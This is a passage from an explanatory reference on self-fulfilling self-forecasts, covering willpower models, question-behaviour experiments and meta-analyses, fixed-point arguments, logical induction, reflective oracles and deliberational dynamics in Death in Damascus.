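- Holding out brings a later benefit of 10 and costs 4 in craving, so it is worth 6.
- Trying and then giving up is worth 2.
- Not trying is worth 1, but in the morning the temptation makes it feel like 4.

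On Sunday she has no future to protect, so she holds out if she is strong-willed and gives up if she isn't. Trying is therefore worth 6 to a strong-willed person and 2 to a weak-willed one. She tries only if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to be strong-willed, since 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.

Suppose she is in fact weak-willed, and on Saturday afternoon the craving feels like 8.5. Holding out gains her only 8 more than giving up, so she would give up if only Saturday mattered. But giving up would convince her that she is weak-willed, so she wouldn't try on Sunday and would lose another 1. Holding out is therefore worth 9 more than giving up, which is greater than 8.5, so she holds out.

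This works if she starts the weekend at least 50% confident that she is strong-willed. Suppose she is only one-third confident. If weak-willed people always held out on Saturday, she would learn nothing from doing so. Her confidence would still be one third on Sunday and she wouldn't try, so she would have no reason to hold out on Saturday either. In equilibrium, a weak-willed person holds out half the time, and holding out then raises her confidence to exactly 50%. If she started the weekend much less confident, she wouldn't try in the first place.

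The motive also depends on her remembering a lapse. If she expects to forget it, giving in does her no harm on Sunday. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why keeping records helps, and they quote Ainslie's 1992 remark that patients tend to act on impulse less often when they write down each occasion. Another passage they quote from him suggests that people who give in some of the time have most at stake, since those who never give in have no need of self-control and those who nearly always give in have lost hope. For a person between these extremes, the current choice is likely to "swing his expectation of future rewards one way or the other".

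The same mechanism can make people too strict. Suppose a strong-willed runner has a fever and would do better to stay in bed. If she would later take any missed run as proof of a weak will, she may run anyway to protect her confidence. Bénabou and Tirole explain the behaviour of misers and workaholics this way. In their model, compulsive behaviour is more likely when people have little confidence in their willpower and can't easily check their own excuses.

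A more confident runner may be able to follow either of two self-confirming rules. Under a rule that accepts illness as an excuse, strong-willed people rest when they are ill, so she learns little about her willpower from missing a run during a fever. Under a rule that accepts no excuses, only weak-willed people miss a run, so if she misses one, she concludes that she is weak-willed. Her forecast for the next day then no longer gives her a reason to try.

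The evidence for this account is indirect. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001), in which a third of participants switched from a smaller, immediate payment to a larger, later one after learning that they would face the same choice four more times. This suggests that people link their choices, but not that they do so to protect their opinion of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had tested that directly.

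Bulley and Schacter (2022) object that people don't consistently reason like players in a bargaining game. They note that Ainslie allows the bargaining to happen below awareness, or without any explicit representation, and want a clearer account of the mechanism. If a person represents nothing about her future choices, it is hard to say what her forecast is. Hofmeyr (2021), in *Willpower without risk?*, points out that Ainslie's framework has no formal place for uncertainty or subjective beliefs. Without one, the framework gives no way to work out how much a fall in confidence from 70% to 50% would weaken a person's resolve. Bénabou and Tirole's model does, but only for someone who calculates as carefully as they assume.

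### Confidence in one's ability

People's forecasts of what they will do also depend on what they think they are capable of. In *Self-confidence and personal motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) argue that confidence in one's abilities generally increases motivation, which makes confidence valuable to people with imperfect willpower. Their reason, given in an earlier version, *Self-Confidence*, is that in most tasks effort achieves more for people with more ability. A person who expects to procrastinate therefore has an incentive to protect her future self's confidence, but she must weigh this against the risks of overconfidence.

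When ability is a substitute for effort, confidence leads to complacency instead. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and avoiding the work of studying at 3. She believes she is talented with probability r. In a hard exam, studying raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points for a talented student and by 20 for others. Studying is then worth 2 + 4r to her, so she studies if r is above 25%. In an easy exam, talented students nearly always pass, so studying adds 5 percentage points for them and 50 for others. It is then worth 5 − 4.5r to her, and she studies only if r is below about 44%. A student who is 80% sure of her talent will therefore study for the hard exam but not the easy one.

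Low confidence can also make an agent's low forecast accurate and so hide its ability. An agent might be able to solve 80% of the puzzles it meets if it worked at them, but believe it could solve only 20%. It then avoids puzzles when possible and gives up quickly on the rest, because it doesn't expect more effort to help. It also makes plans that assume it will fail. If it ends up solving 20%, its forecast is accurate, its record seems to support its low opinion of itself, and for most purposes it really is bad at puzzles.

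An agent that avoids puzzles might keep avoiding them even after learning that it is good at them. If it doesn't expect to remain confident, it will expect to avoid or abandon puzzles later, and it won't bother to start one that it thinks it will never finish. To carry out a long plan, it needs to trust that it will still trust itself later. Some people who work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, informally call this kind of momentum "steam". In its simplest sense, an action's steam is the probability the agent assigns to taking that action. Each time a person resists a biscuit, for example, she gives herself evidence that she is someone who resists biscuits, and her plan to eat less gains steam.

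An agent's motive to act doesn't always grow with its confidence that it will act. An agent that is certain it will do a task eventually may see no harm in putting it off again, which is how the procrastination paradox begins. The idea that confidence motivates action is still too loose to yield a response function. It also combines the chance that the agent will try with the chance that it will succeed if it tries, which the exam example keeps separate.

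Whether confidence is rising or falling may matter as well as its level. In *A Theory of Self-Prospection*, Borisova and Vellodi (2024) model a person who is learning a skill, such as playing an instrument, without knowing whether she has the talent for it. She gives too much weight to the present and is tempted to quit. They compare two kinds of feedback. One reveals only results that show she lacks talent, so her confidence rises while she hears nothing, and the other reveals only results that show she has it, so her confidence falls while she waits.

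They find that the first kind of feedback is never worse for her and is sometimes better. When her confidence is rising, she can foresee herself continuing, which gives her a reason to continue now. When it is falling towards the point where she would quit, she considers only what the next moment of practice might reveal. For a person without present bias, both kinds of feedback lead to the same behaviour. The result doesn't depend on deceiving her, because she knows which kind of feedback she is getting and draws the correct conclusions from silence.

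### Private credences and public reports

Expectations, evidence about willpower and confidence in ability all affect a person through what she privately believes, so she doesn't need to tell anyone her forecast. If the shopper at the $1.50 shoe shop tells her friends she is 90% likely to buy, but her actual credence is 40%, she still won't buy, because going home without the shoes wouldn't feel like much of a loss.

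An agent's stake in accuracy applies to whichever forecast is scored. An agent that privately dislikes being wrong can score its own credence, but a reputation for accuracy depends on a forecast reported to others. Suppose the agent in the logistic model, with k = 3, privately puts its chance of acting at 40% but reports 90%, and the score depends on the report. Its chance of acting is then 93%, so the exaggerated report is nearly accurate and the sincere credence is far too low. If the agent understands its own response function, it should raise its credence to 93% as soon as it has made the report.

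Telling someone else a forecast can also strengthen its private effects by leaving a record. A runner who has told a friend that she will train every week will find it harder to forget a missed week, and on Bénabou and Tirole's account this gives her more reason not to miss one.

Cautious forecasts also carry a risk, because they can make an agent less likely to act. Suppose the same agent reports a 30% chance of acting, to leave itself room for failure. If it is penalized for inaccuracy in both directions, its chance of acting drops from 55% to 27%. If it is penalized only for falling short of its forecast, the chance rises to about 62%, because even a modest forecast gives it an added reason to act.

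## What experiments on people have found

Psychologists have been testing since at least 1980 whether predicting an act makes people more likely to do it. In the usual experiment, researchers ask only one of two groups to predict whether they will do something, then compare what the two groups do.

### Errors that partly erase themselves

The psychologist Steven Sherman described an early experiment of this kind in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). He asked students to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the request came later, 31% of the students who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't, according to Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*.

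Compared with that 4%, the students had overestimated their willingness by 45 percentage points. But making the prediction changed what they did, which reduced the error to 18 points. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing", although 40% of the original error remained.

Greenwald and colleagues tried the technique on students at Ohio State University before the US presidential election of 1984. In their first experiment, they phoned 62 unregistered students during the last two days before the voter registration deadline. They asked everyone whether they knew where and by when to register, and told those who didn't. They then asked 32 of the students, chosen by drawing slips, whether they expected to register. They asked those who said yes for their most important reason. In the second experiment, they repeated the procedure with 60 registered students on the evening before the election,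 this time asking the chosen students whether they would vote.

| Study and act | Predicted they would | Did so after predicting | Did so without predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman: agreeing to volunteer | 49% | 31% | 4% |
| Greenwald and colleagues: registering | 69% | 16% | 7% |
| Greenwald and colleagues: voting | 100% | 81% | 57% |

The last two rows count only the registrations and votes that the researchers found in records for the university area. The difference in registration wasn't statistically significant. The difference in voting was significant by the usual threshold, but wouldn't have been if one fewer student in the prediction group had voted. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that it also isn't significant on a stricter version of the test. Both groups received a phone call about the election, so being reminded of it can't explain the difference. But only the prediction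 group had to give a reason, and that might explain it.

Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich ran a much larger experiment that tested the effect of making a prediction separately from the effect of giving a reason. They phoned 1,160 registered voters in a New England town just before the presidential primary of March 2000. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, they divided the voters into four groups. One group predicted whether they would vote, another gave their most important reason for voting, and a third did both. The control group answered only two demographic questions.

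Turnout didn't differ significantly between the groups. Earlier research suggested that predictions might most influence occasional voters, but Smith, Gerber and Orlich found no effect on them either. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 290 voters. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of 24 percentage points, as in the Ohio experiment, but could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points. The researchers suggest that their results may differ because they studied a different population.

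### The average effect

Asking people about an action can change whether they take it, which psychologists now call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests of this effect. Some tests asked people to predict what they would do, and others asked what they intended to do. The average effect was d = 0.24, where d is the difference between people who were asked and people who weren't, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If half the people in a group would have acted without being asked, an effect of this size would raise the proportion to about 60%.

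Wood and colleagues found that the effect was larger for easy acts, for socially desirable ones and among students. For risky behaviour, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. In one study they describe, researchers asked students about their intentions to exercise, and the share who reported exercising two months later rose from 14% to 26%.

In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared these results with their own review, which covered only randomised trials. In 33 trials on health behaviour they had found d = 0.09, enough to raise the rate of a behaviour from 50% to about 54%. The equivalent figure from Wood and colleagues was 0.29, and they estimated that 71% of the variation between those studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

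Part of the gap arises because the two reviews classified behaviour differently. When Rodrigues and colleagues reanalysed their trials using categories like those of the larger review, the effect on health behaviour rose to 0.14, still about half of 0.29. The larger review also included studies that didn't assign people to groups at random and did not include a standard assessment of the risk of bias.

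Both reviews found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Wood and colleagues corrected for it with "trim and fill", a method that estimates missing results from gaps in the pattern of published ones. The effect shrank but remained significant. Publication bias is a particular worry here because researchers often test the question-behaviour effect as a sideline to another study, and may not mention the test if they find nothing.

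Researchers can guard against this by preregistering a trial (publishing the plan before they collect data). Rodrigues and colleagues found only one preregistered trial for their review, and it showed no effect. They also cite two large trials from 2015 and 2016, on bowel cancer screening and organ donor registration, and neither showed an effect.

Spangenberg and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after reviewing 104 studies with more than 2 million participants. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), a press release about their work, reports that asking people about an act can change behaviour consistently and significantly. A sample that large makes the average effect unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't correct for unpublished studies. The randomised trials are the better guide, and they suggest an effect of a few percentage points at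 most for a typical health behaviour.

### Being asked and being confident

These experiments compare people who made a forecast with people who weren't asked for one, so they don't show how behaviour varies with the size of the forecast, which is what the response function f(q) describes. All 32 students in the prediction group of the Ohio voting experiment said they would vote, so the experiment can't show how a less confident prediction would have affected turnout. Comparing people who say yes with people who say no wouldn't settle this either, because those who say yes are probably already keener to vote.

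Some explanations of the question-behaviour effect don't involve confidence. One is that a question about voting makes a person think of her attitude to voting, and she then acts on it. Another is that the question reminds her that she ought to vote and hasn't always done so, and she votes to relieve the discomfort this causes. Either process could affect someone who answers "probably not". The first could also discourage people who dislike the act, and Wood and colleagues cite studies in which questions did this.

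A third explanation, closer to a self-fulfilling forecast, is that people answer the question by imagining themselves acting. If the act is easy to imagine, they become more confident that they will do it, and that confidence makes them more likely to do it.

Wood and colleagues looked for indirect signs of all these processes. For example, they had independent raters judge how uncomfortable people would feel if they failed to do what they had predicted, then checked whether the effect was larger when the rated discomfort was greater. They found little support for any of the explanations. UC Irvine nevertheless presents discomfort as the explanation.

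To test whether confidence matters, researchers would have to change the forecast and nothing else. An experiment by Derek Koehler and Connie Poon (2006), described in *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014), comes fairly close. Participants estimated the chance that they would take part in a later online survey to help a student's research. The researchers told some of them that their help was crucial and others only that it would be useful. The first group reported stronger intentions and forecast a higher chance of taking part, but the message had relatively little effect on whether they did.

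This suggests that f was fairly flat, at least for a small favour where a wrong forecast probably mattered little to the participants. The message raised their intentions as well as their forecasts, which should, if anything, have made the forecasts look more influential than they were. By contrast, a reminder just before the survey began barely changed people's forecasts but substantially increased participation.

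These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens after a person starts a task. Voting takes one trip, and Sherman counted how many students agreed to volunteer, not how many stayed for three hours. Wood and colleagues mention effects up to 12 months after the question, but the act itself may still have been quick. The exercise study comes closer to testing sustained effort, although it relied on students' own reports. Since the effect is larger for easy acts, there is no good reason to expect it to keep someone working through a long project.

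Predicted completion times don't always come true. People who hope to finish a task promptly tend to underestimate how long it will take, as Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Johanna Peetz discussed in 2010. But an optimistic forecast can be wrong and still influence the finishing time. For example, a person who predicts three days and takes five might have taken seven if she had made no prediction.

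### How accurate self-forecasts are

In *Overconfident Prediction of Future Actions and Outcomes by Self and Others* (1990), Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross asked 92 students to predict what they and their roommates would do later in the academic year, such as whether they would go to the beach. When predicting their own actions, the students were 78.7% confident on average and right 69.1% of the time. For their roommates, the figures were 77.4% and 66.3%. The students were about 10 points overconfident in both cases, and predicted their own actions only slightly better than their roommates'. They were most clearly overconfident when they predicted something that most students didn't do.

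In a study that Griffin and Tversky published in 1992, 24 people played games in which they could cooperate with a partner or not, and they predicted their own moves more accurately than their partners'. They were 84% confident about their own moves and right 81% of the time. They were almost as confident about their partners' moves, at 83%, but were right only 68% of the time.

One cause of overconfidence is that people base their forecasts on how strongly they currently intend to act. In another study by Koehler and Poon, students estimated the chance that they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Their estimates closely followed the strength of their intentions, but the donation rate rose much less steeply with intention. Only about 20% of the students donated.

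Poon and colleagues investigated whether people forget what might get in the way of their plans. In one study, shoppers leaving a hardware store estimated the chance that they would finish a home or garden project within 30 days, and the researchers later found out what 130 of them had done. In another, 266 adults in Ontario did the same for projects they hoped to complete within three months but hadn't started. Asking some participants to think about obstacles and competing demands before making a forecast didn't make the forecasts more realistic. A statistical model with the best possible weights for these barriers also predicted no better than the participants did.

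They concluded that people know about the barriers but still put too much weight on their intentions. A person may admit that work could keep her from painting the living room and still be just as confident that she will paint it, because she really does intend to.

Past behaviour helps correct people's predictions about themselves. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found in a series of studies that people predicted themselves better when they considered how often they had done similar things. Rogers and Aida, in *Vote Self-Prediction*, found that many people who said they would vote didn't, and many who said they wouldn't vote did. Frequent voters were more accurate when they predicted that they would vote, and infrequent voters when they predicted that they wouldn't.

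However, an accuracy figure can't show whether a person knows herself well or makes her forecasts come true. Suppose two people each forecast an 80% chance of doing each of a hundred tasks, and each completes 80. For the first, f(q) = 0.8 whatever she forecasts, so she has estimated her reliability correctly. For the second, f(q) = q, so she would have completed about 50 if she had forecast 50%.

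The Ohio voting experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Of the students who predicted that they would vote, 81% did, compared with 57% of those who made no prediction. If predicting had no effect, the first group would probably have been right only about 57% of the time. The experiment is too small for these figures to be reliable, but without the second group nobody would have had reason to suspect that making the predictions had made them more accurate.

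One person who kept a record of their own forecasts put a probability on each of 20 to 50 planned tasks every week for about a year and a half, and reported good calibration and a sense of achieving more. This is an anecdote, with no comparable weeks without forecasts. The person also hid the probabilities until the end of each week so that they wouldn't influence the work. This may have reduced their influence, but the person would still have had the expectations behind them.

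### Predictions that come from a machine

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) did vary the prediction at random, but it was an AI's prediction rather than the participants' own. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, in which participants could take Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing if the AI had predicted that they would take both. The contents were final before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always earned $1 more than taking Box B alone.

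In a study with 601 people, between 42% and 45% gave up the extra dollar and took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with about 15% when they believed that a random generator had decided what was in the box. Some of those who took only Box B said they had expected the AI to predict a cautious choice, so they did the opposite, a little like Bob, who defies forecasts.

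Another 201 people played five rounds and, after each choice, saw a prediction that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had in fact set the predictions themselves, so that about half of the participants saw "both boxes" in every round and the rest always saw "only Box B". In the "both boxes" group, the share who took only Box B fell from about half in the first round to 31% in the fifth, so behaviour moved towards the prediction. In the other group, that share stayed about the same. Across both groups, the proportion of correct predictions rose from 51% to 59%, although the predictions never changed.

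The payoffs offer a simpler explanation than the self-fulfilling prophecy that Naito and Shirado describe. In the "both boxes" group, Box B was empty every time. Anyone who took it alone earned nothing and then learned that taking both would have earned $1. That is a good reason to switch, even for someone who doesn't care what an AI predicts. In the other group, people who took only Box B earned $3 each time, so they had less reason to change. The researchers didn't run the five rounds with a random generator. A group that found Box B empty in every round, with no mention of a prediction, would show how much of the change in choices came from the payoffs alone.

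## Whether repeated revision settles on a stable confidence

The Duolingo forecast went from 75% to 90%, and its writer could have kept revising it. Repeated revision ends in an accurate figure only if a self-confirming forecast exists and the revisions lead to it. Even when such a forecast exists, an agent can revise forever without reaching it, though it would have been accurate if the agent had started there.

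### When an accurate forecast exists

For a single act, a graph of f shows when a self-confirming forecast exists. The forecast is on the horizontal axis, the actual chance is on the vertical axis, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A chance can't be below 0 or above 1, so f starts on or above the diagonal when the forecast is 0 and ends on or below it when the forecast is 1. If f has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-confirming.

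The argument must be more general when an agent forecasts several acts, because its forecast for one task may affect its work on another. Suppose a person forecasts twenty tasks for the coming week, and being confident about her tax return makes her neglect it in favour of a report. Her forecast is a list of twenty probabilities, and f turns it into a list of twenty actual chances. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, always leaves at least one point unchanged. So if f is continuous, at least one list of forecasts would match the actual chances for all twenty tasks.

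Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this theorem in 1954 to answer a long-standing doubt about prediction in social science. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because a published forecast can defeat itself. Their main example was the market for a commodity whose suppliers react to a published price forecast. In their model, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, a published forecast of P leads to an actual price of R(P). If R is continuous and the price stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast is correct, meaning that R(P) = P. Herbert Simon also used the theorem in 1954, to make the same argument about election polls and the votes they influence.

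The theorem alone isn't enough to work out which figure to publish. The forecaster also has to know R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct forecast could therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought Grunberg and Modigliani's argument depended on convergence. A forecaster would publish a figure, see the public's reaction make it wrong, and keep publishing corrections, which would eventually become accurate if they converged. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a "tempting mistake". A forecaster who knows the reaction function R can solve the equation in advance and publish once, even if a series of corrections would not converge.

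Other critics questioned whether the theorem applies at all. The cosmologist John D. Barrow objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that it doesn't cover discrete things like choices. A single agent either acts or doesn't, but its probability of acting can still vary smoothly with its forecast, which weakens the objection. Rounding the forecast also does little harm. If f has a slope of −2 near the fixed point, an agent that rounds to the nearest whole percentage will be wrong by at most about 1.5 points. The objection is serious for an agent like Bob, who always acts at a forecast of 49% and never at 50%.

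*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that the burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" and not really mathematical. The argument has some merit, since the theorem gives no reason to believe that real people or publics respond continuously. Continuous responses by individuals may also not guarantee that a correct prediction exists for a whole economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

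*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) addresses how to find an accurate forecast, which the 1954 proofs had left open. The forecaster doesn't know f, which can have jumps, but it makes a series of forecasts and observes the outcome of each. In one procedure, it chooses each new figure so that its past errors on similar figures cancel out. After many rounds, it makes each forecast using a rule picked at random from those it has already used. The guaranteed limit on its average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes about four times as many rounds.

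Choosing the forecast at random makes jumps manageable. In Perdomo's example, the actual chance is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones, so no single forecast is accurate. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 50.2%, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.2% of the time after the second. The average forecast and the average outcome are then both 50.1%. Each forecast is still wrong by a point, but the errors cancel if the two are treated as the same forecast.

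The same example shows that an accurate forecast can still score poorly. The forecaster's average Brier penalty is about 0.25, close to the worst possible here. If it always forecast 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the penalty would be 0.01.

### When revision leads to it

Suppose an agent keeps replacing its forecast q with f(q). On one of the lines invented earlier for the Duolingo streak, f(q) = 0.75 + 0.2q, an agent that starts at 75% revises its forecast to 90%, 93%, 93.6% and so on, approaching 93.75%. Because the slope is 0.2, each revision leaves a fifth of the previous gap between the forecast and that limit.

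More generally, suppose the slope of f is never more than c in size, where c is less than 1. Each revision then multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most c, so the forecast approaches that point wherever it starts. There can be only one fixed point, because revision would bring any two closer together, yet it leaves fixed points unchanged. In Koehler and Poon's experiment on taking part in a survey, f seemed to be fairly flat, and an agent with an f like that would need only one or two revisions to settle.

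If f slopes downwards, the forecast overshoots. For the student who panics about her deadline, f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. If she starts at 90%, her successive forecasts of missing it are 90%, 26%, 64%, 41%, 55% and 47%, which approach 50% from alternate sides.

Steeper response functions can behave quite differently. An example is the logistic model built for this reference, f(q) = σ((b + k(2q − 1))/s), where k is the accuracy stake, b the net benefit of acting and s the spread of the random costs. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, the agent has a 62% chance of acting when nothing depends on its forecast. The table shows eight successive revisions for this agent.

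| Revision | k = 1, starting at 50% | k = 4, starting at 35% | k = 4, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 68% | 30% | 48% |
| 3 | 70% | 25% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 18% | 75% |
| 5 | 72% | 12% | 93% |
| 6 | 72% | 7% | 98% |
| 7 | 72% | 5% | 99% |
| 8 | 72% | 4% | 99% |

With k = 1, the slope is never more than 0.5 and the agent's confidence always settles at about 72%. It rises to 38%, 56%, 65%, 69% and 71% if it starts at 0%, and falls to 82%, 76% and 73% if it starts at 100%.

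With k = 4, the self-confirming forecasts are about 4%, 37% and 99%. An agent that starts below 37% ends up at 4%, and one that starts above 37% ends up at 99%. The agents in the last two columns have the same task and motives, and their first forecasts differ by only five points. An agent that starts at 62%, its chance of acting when nothing depends on the forecast, ends up near 99%.

A fixed point is attractive if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1, and repulsive if the slope is below −1 or above 1. The slope is about 1.9 at 37% and about 0.3 and 0.1 at the other two fixed points, so the agent moves away from 37% unless it starts exactly there. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run also has two attractive fixed points, at 10% and 90%, with slopes of 0.4 and 0.64, and a repulsive one at 60%, with a slope of about 1.2.

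### Moving only part of the way

A repulsive fixed point can also be a function's only fixed point. Take the self-defeating function f(q) = σ(−4(2q − 1)), which is the logistic model with b = 0 and k = −4. This agent is a less reliable version of Bob. A forecast of 50% is accurate, but an agent that starts at 60% revises its forecast to 31%, 82%, 7%, 97%, 2% and 98%, then alternates between about 2% and 98% indefinitely.

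Suppose the agent moves its forecast only halfway to f(q) each time. Its forecasts are 60%, 46%, 52%, 49%, 51% and 50%. Halfway revision averages the old forecast, which has a slope of 1, with f, which has a slope of −2 at the fixed point. The combined slope is −0.5, so the gap between the forecast and the fixed point roughly halves and changes sign with each revision. The forecasts converge from any starting point, because the combined slope is never more than 0.5 in size.

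If the agent moves a fraction a of the way, the combined slope is 1 − a + a × (the slope of f). When f has a slope of −2, the combined slope is between −1 and 1 as long as a is below two thirds. But if f has a slope above 1, the combined slope is above 1 too, however small a is. Smaller steps can therefore stop an agent from overshooting, but they can't make nearby forecasts converge to 37%. An agent that starts at 35% will still end up at 4%, only more slowly.

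Palacio-Vera finds a similar pattern in a crowd whose members revise their expectations after each forecast error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a hermit and fully corrects the last error, the crowd swings back and forth indefinitely, but the swings die out if people correct only part of the error. He compares this to the "cobweb" models that economists developed in the 1930s to study farm prices. With equal numbers of hermits and trackers, the two reactions cancel out and the crowd settles after one round. If everyone is a tracker, any forecast that everyone believes comes true, as when f(q) = q.

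In his model, any partial correction is enough for the forecast to settle, because a crowd of hermits has a slope of −1. The self-defeating agent has a slope of −2, so correcting 90% of the gap would still leave its forecast oscillating. How small the corrections must be depends on how strongly the agent reacts to its own forecasts.

### "I will do it exactly if my forecast is below one half"

If Bob forecasts his own acts and acts only when the forecast is below 50%, no forecast is self-confirming, so partial revision doesn't help him. Full revision takes him from 30% to 100%, then to 0%, then back to 100%. Halfway revision takes him from 30% to 65%, 33%, 66% and so on, eventually alternating between one third and two thirds. If his steps kept shrinking at a suitable rate, his forecast would approach 50% but never be accurate.

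Logicians face the same problem with sentences that refer to their own probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a way for a program to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. It works like a market in which simple programs trade shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a share serves as the statement's probability. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

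Suppose a market prices a new sentence each day, of the form "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share makes 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader profits by selling. Traders would exploit any lasting gap between the price and 50 cents, so the prices approach 50 cents as the days go by.

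Each sentence is still true or false, depending on whether its price is slightly below 50 cents. The market can stay near 50 cents because its traders have to vary their purchases smoothly with the price, so none of them can buy a full share at 49.999 cents and sell one at 50. This restriction also lets the market find its daily prices, since the proof that suitable prices exist uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which requires continuity.

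Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015, use randomness instead. A program can ask such an oracle whether a given program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle has to answer correctly unless the probability equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A constant answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always output 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. Its probability is then exactly at the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

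The oracle adds the randomness that Bob lacked, so even an agent that defies every answer has a consistent probability. However, the agent can't find out for certain whether its probability is exactly one half or slightly above or below it. A reflective oracle is also an idealisation, since no ordinary program could answer all the questions it answers.

### Deliberation and Death in Damascus

An agent can also revise its forecast because it keeps changing its mind about which option is better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a theory of this process, called deliberational dynamics, in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. The standard example is a problem Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, based on an old story.

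A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago from reliable predictions, lists the city where Death will be, and the man will die if he is there. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer, and if he expects to stay, Aleppo looks safer for the same reason.

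Suppose the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city he chooses, and his credence that he will go to Aleppo is q. His credence that the book says Aleppo is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. Under causal decision theory, an agent values an option by what it would bring about, given his current beliefs about facts the option can't influence, such as what the book says. So the man values Aleppo at 0.9 − 0.8q, the chance that the book says Damascus, and Damascus at 0.1 + 0.8q. When q is 20%, Aleppo seems to offer a 74% chance of survival and Damascus 26%. When q is 80%, the figures are reversed. They are equal only when q is 50%.

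On Skyrms's approach, the man raises his credence in an option when it looks better than his current prospects, which are the average value of the options weighted by how likely he thinks he is to choose each. The online simulator that wo (2008) published as *Deliberation Dynamics* uses one rule of this kind. Let g be the amount by which the better option beats the average, and let m be a constant that slows the agent down. If Aleppo is better, the new credence in going there is

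(mq + g)/(m + g),

and if Damascus is better, it is mq/(m + g).

At q = 20%, the average is 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.356, so g = 0.74 − 0.356 = 0.384. With m = 1, the man's credence rises to 42%, then 46%, then 48%, and approaches 50%. With m = 0.1, it jumps to 83%, falls to 15%, and keeps swinging between about 85% and 15%. wo advises users to increase the constant if they don't reach an equilibrium. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that if the man revises continuously, he is sure to reach the equilibrium without oscillating. If he revises in steps, he may oscillate, but he will still reach it if the steps shrink suitably.

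At the equilibrium, neither city looks better, so he has no reason to revise further. His credence isn't self-confirming, though. Armendt says that the man's act will depend on how he breaks the tie, and a credence of 50% is accurate if he tosses a fair coin. Suppose the journey to Aleppo is unpleasant enough to offset a 10-point gain in his chance of survival. Aleppo is then worth 0.8 − 0.8q, and the equilibrium moves to about 44%. If he still breaks the tie with a fair coin, his credence will be stable but wrong by about six points.

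*Dynamic deliberation* suggests reading the equilibrium as the best estimate of what the agent would do if she had to choose in that state. This reading assumes that deliberation changes her inclinations exactly as the theory specifies. The equilibrium credence is then also self-confirming, but without that assumption the agent needs evidence about how she breaks ties.

The man in Death in Damascus can never settle on a city. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, Armendt observes that a causal decision theorist's deliberation may converge on near-certainty that she will take both boxes, because becoming more confident of this doesn't make taking only one box look better.

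### Objections to stopping at the equilibrium

Oddly, at the equilibrium the man gives himself a 50% chance of survival in each city and is also 90% sure that he will die. Both figures follow from his beliefs. He doesn't know which city the book names, only that it is probably the one he will end up in.

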